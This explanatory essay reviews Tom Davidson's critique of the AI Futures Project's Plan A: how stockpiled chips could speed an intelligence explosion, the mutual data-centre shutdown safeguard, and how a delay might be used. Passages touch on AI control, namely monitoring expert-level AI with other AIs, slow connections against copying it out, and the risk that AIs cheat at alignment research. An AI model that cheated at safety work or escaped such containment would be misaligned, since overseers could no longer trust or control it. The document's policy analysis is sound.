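Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, defines an intelligence explosion in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* as a rapid increase in AI's abilities once AI can design better AI. In July 2026, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson replied to the AI Futures Project in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which compares the accumulating chips to wood stacked inside a city with a fire at the gates.

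Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of *F* and each tenfold rise multiplies the speed by *k*, the explosion goes faster by

$$k^{\log_{10} F}$$

A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises, so the explosion would be 5 × 5, or 25, times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gave a lower guess in an August interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. He thought ten times as much compute would make progress about three times faster. The table shows how long an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would last:

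| Speed-up from ten times as much compute | In 2033, with 100 times the compute | In 2040, with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Threefold | 41 days | 4.5 days |

The guesses differ a good deal, but either would leave governments very little time to respond.

Greenblatt's formula partly supports both. By that formula, running ten times as many experiments makes research 2.8 times faster, close to Kokotajlo's figure. If AI does the research, however, ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many researchers, and increasing both experiments and researchers tenfold makes progress ten times faster. Davidson's factor of five lies between these two results. But nobody has observed a lab whose compute suddenly rose a hundredfold, let alone ten-thousandfold, so all these figures are extrapolations.

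A comment on the copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong points out that more chips can't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week, a larger data centre may let researchers run more experiments that week but won't bring the result forward. If such waiting took up 5 per cent of a one-year explosion, or about 18 days, then making the rest 625 times faster would still leave a total of about 19 days. Davidson's estimate of less than a day in 2040 is therefore probably too short, although 19 days is still very fast.

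Banned methods would accumulate along with chips. Under the agreement, companies could keep researching new methods as long as they published them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once. By then, more countries and companies would also have enough compute to try an intelligence explosion, so there would be more of them to watch.

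### When the gamble is worth taking

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes sceptics who think limited hardware would prevent an explosion. If they are right, Plan A could remove the shortage that keeps people safe.

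One can work out how reliable the agreement has to be. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the risk of catastrophe without the plan, *R*<sub>h</sub> the risk if the agreement holds, and *R*<sub>b</sub> the risk if it breaks down after chips have accumulated. The plan reduces total risk if the chance of a breakdown is less than

$$\frac{R_0 - R_h}{R_b - R_h}$$

Someone who puts these risks at 80, 15 and 90 per cent should support Plan A unless they think a breakdown is more than 87 per cent likely. Someone who puts them at 10, 3 and 40 per cent should reject it if they think a breakdown is more than 19 per cent likely. These figures are invented, but they show why two people who agree about overhang can disagree about the plan.

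### Mutual shutdown

The AI Futures Project anticipated the overhang objection and included a safeguard in Plan A that it calls mutually assured compute destruction. America would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If the agreement collapsed, each country would lose the compute it had added since the agreement took effect but keep stored compute equal to what it had before. The safeguard resembles an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.

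Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons. Detecting a violation might take several days, by which time an intelligence explosion could be nearly over. The country that cheated could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or prepared troops to defend its data centres. He worries most that the other country might choose not to retaliate.

Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears being destroyed in return. If America broke the AI agreement, the same fear could stop China from destroying American data centres, since China would expect to lose its own. Retaliating would also leave China further behind. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, America has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but America has 80 per cent of the compute in storage and China has 8 per cent. After a mutual shutdown, with only stored compute left, China would therefore fall from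 more than half of America's compute to a tenth.

To prevent a quick recovery, the countries would have to destroy chip factories and much of their robot industry. By then, these could make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, but this would create a new danger if those systems made a mistake.

Kokotajlo regards mutual shutdown as a useful backup but thinks Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. If the agreement broke down, he argues, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, so preparing a less violent way to disable them would be safer. He also expects that in a conflict China would seize the American data centres in Mongolia and America would seize the Chinese ones in Canada, so the owners would destroy their own chips first.

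This is a fairly good answer to the problem of retaliation, because a country gains directly from seizing its rival's chips but not from destroying them. It works best if the agreement breaks down openly, and doesn't help much against a country that secretly cheats and copies its improved AI to another site before anyone notices. Even a successful shutdown wouldn't fully restore the earlier situation, because everyone would still have the methods that researchers published during the agreement.

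### Which choice is easier to reverse

Davidson would start by having governments ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If they later found that they couldn't make those methods safe, they could allow more chips and rely on larger models instead. Governments that began with Plan A and then decided it was too dangerous would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but thinks this difference favours limiting hardware first.

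The argument leaves out how quickly AI chips wear out. If governments stopped replacing them, most would be gone in about five years without anyone destroying a data centre. The factories would last longer, and their owners would lobby hard to restart them, so Davidson is still right that reversing Plan A would be difficult. Switching in the other direction would be slow, because new factories take years to build.

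A stronger objection is that better methods are even harder to reverse than more chips, as Barnett's ratings suggest. Under Davidson's approach, governments could easily change their chip policy but couldn't make researchers forget what they had learned. Readers of Forethought replied that progress in methods is less predictable, because somebody might discover a far more efficient kind of AI. Davidson accepts that methods are more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. He would tighten security and favour methods that work well only with large amounts of compute.

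Many past improvements in AI methods seem to have been the kind that help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limits on methods won't work without limits on compute. If so, the growth in compute under Plan A would keep making some methods more powerful even while governments tried to restrict them. Limits on chips would slow both the growth in compute and the gains in those methods.

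Governments may also find it easier to control physical objects than research. One critic who joined the discussion with the AI Futures Project imagined an Indian company publishing a way to make its AI more pleasant to use, which turns out to make the AI smarter too. Regulators take months to understand this, and by then companies elsewhere have copied the method. The critic guessed that rules on methods would at most halve the pace of progress. Another participant suggested a version of Plan A that relies mainly on restricting compute and might gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project considered it one of about five plans that could compete with its own.

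Scarcity also has the disadvantage of making hidden chips more valuable. If the known stock shrank from 20 million to 2 million chips, 300,000 hidden chips would go from 1.5 per cent of the total to about 13 per cent. This is one reason the AI Futures Project hesitates over closing chip factories, although the hidden chips would wear out too.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubts that today's kind of AI will cause an intelligence explosion soon, because it learns new skills too slowly, but still considers the accumulating chips the main danger. Sales of today's AI pay for data centres that could run a much more efficient kind of AI if people discover one, even without help from current models. On this view, slower chip growth would reduce the danger without any pause in AI development.

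### What the time would be for

A delay helps only if people can do something useful with it, and it may not last as long as they want. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to wait for many decades. Agreements between rivals tend to break down: the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in full force for barely two years. A hidden project could build superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Computing also gets cheaper, and waiting prolongs the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might prevent.

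Plan A would therefore use the 2030s to make AI safer in stages. Companies would first keep expert-level AI in secure data centres with connections so slow that copying it out would take decades. Other AIs would watch everything it did, and human and AI testers would keep trying to defeat the security. Researchers would then use these AIs to make later ones trustworthy enough to do alignment research without cheating. The best outcome would be a new kind of AI whose safety people could prove mathematically. People would still have to decide whose values it should follow, because even a perfect proof couldn't settle that.

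*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes comments from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks people who work on alignment with AI's help would probably reach wrong answers. He says the honest answer would probably be to stop, and that people are unlikely to listen. He would prefer a full shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to order one. His doubt about AI-assisted alignment work is a serious objection to a delay meant mainly to let AI solve alignment, because the time is wasted if nobody can tell a correct solution from a convincing mistake.

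Some people would use a longer delay to make future researchers more intelligent, mainly by selecting embryos or editing their genes. Kokotajlo replies that raising the whole population's intelligence this way would take at least 40 years, since the first children would have to grow up before most people accepted the idea. He also notes that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

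The benefit of slower chip growth depends on which work needs compute. If safety researchers get a tenth of a lab's chips, halving the lab's supply halves theirs, and they can test and monitor fewer models. Researchers who work mainly on theory would lose much less, and they would have more years to work before dangerous AI arrived. Legislators would also gain time, which they need because more chips can't speed up lawmaking. A lab could protect safety research from a shortage by giving it a larger share of the chips, but it would then have to turn away customers or run fewer experiments on new models.

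Some of the most urgent work needs few chips. Before rival countries could trust a limit on AI, inspectors would need equipment that shows what a data centre is computing without revealing its secrets. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this equipment would take one to two years to develop. Engineers could start now, whatever happens to chip production.
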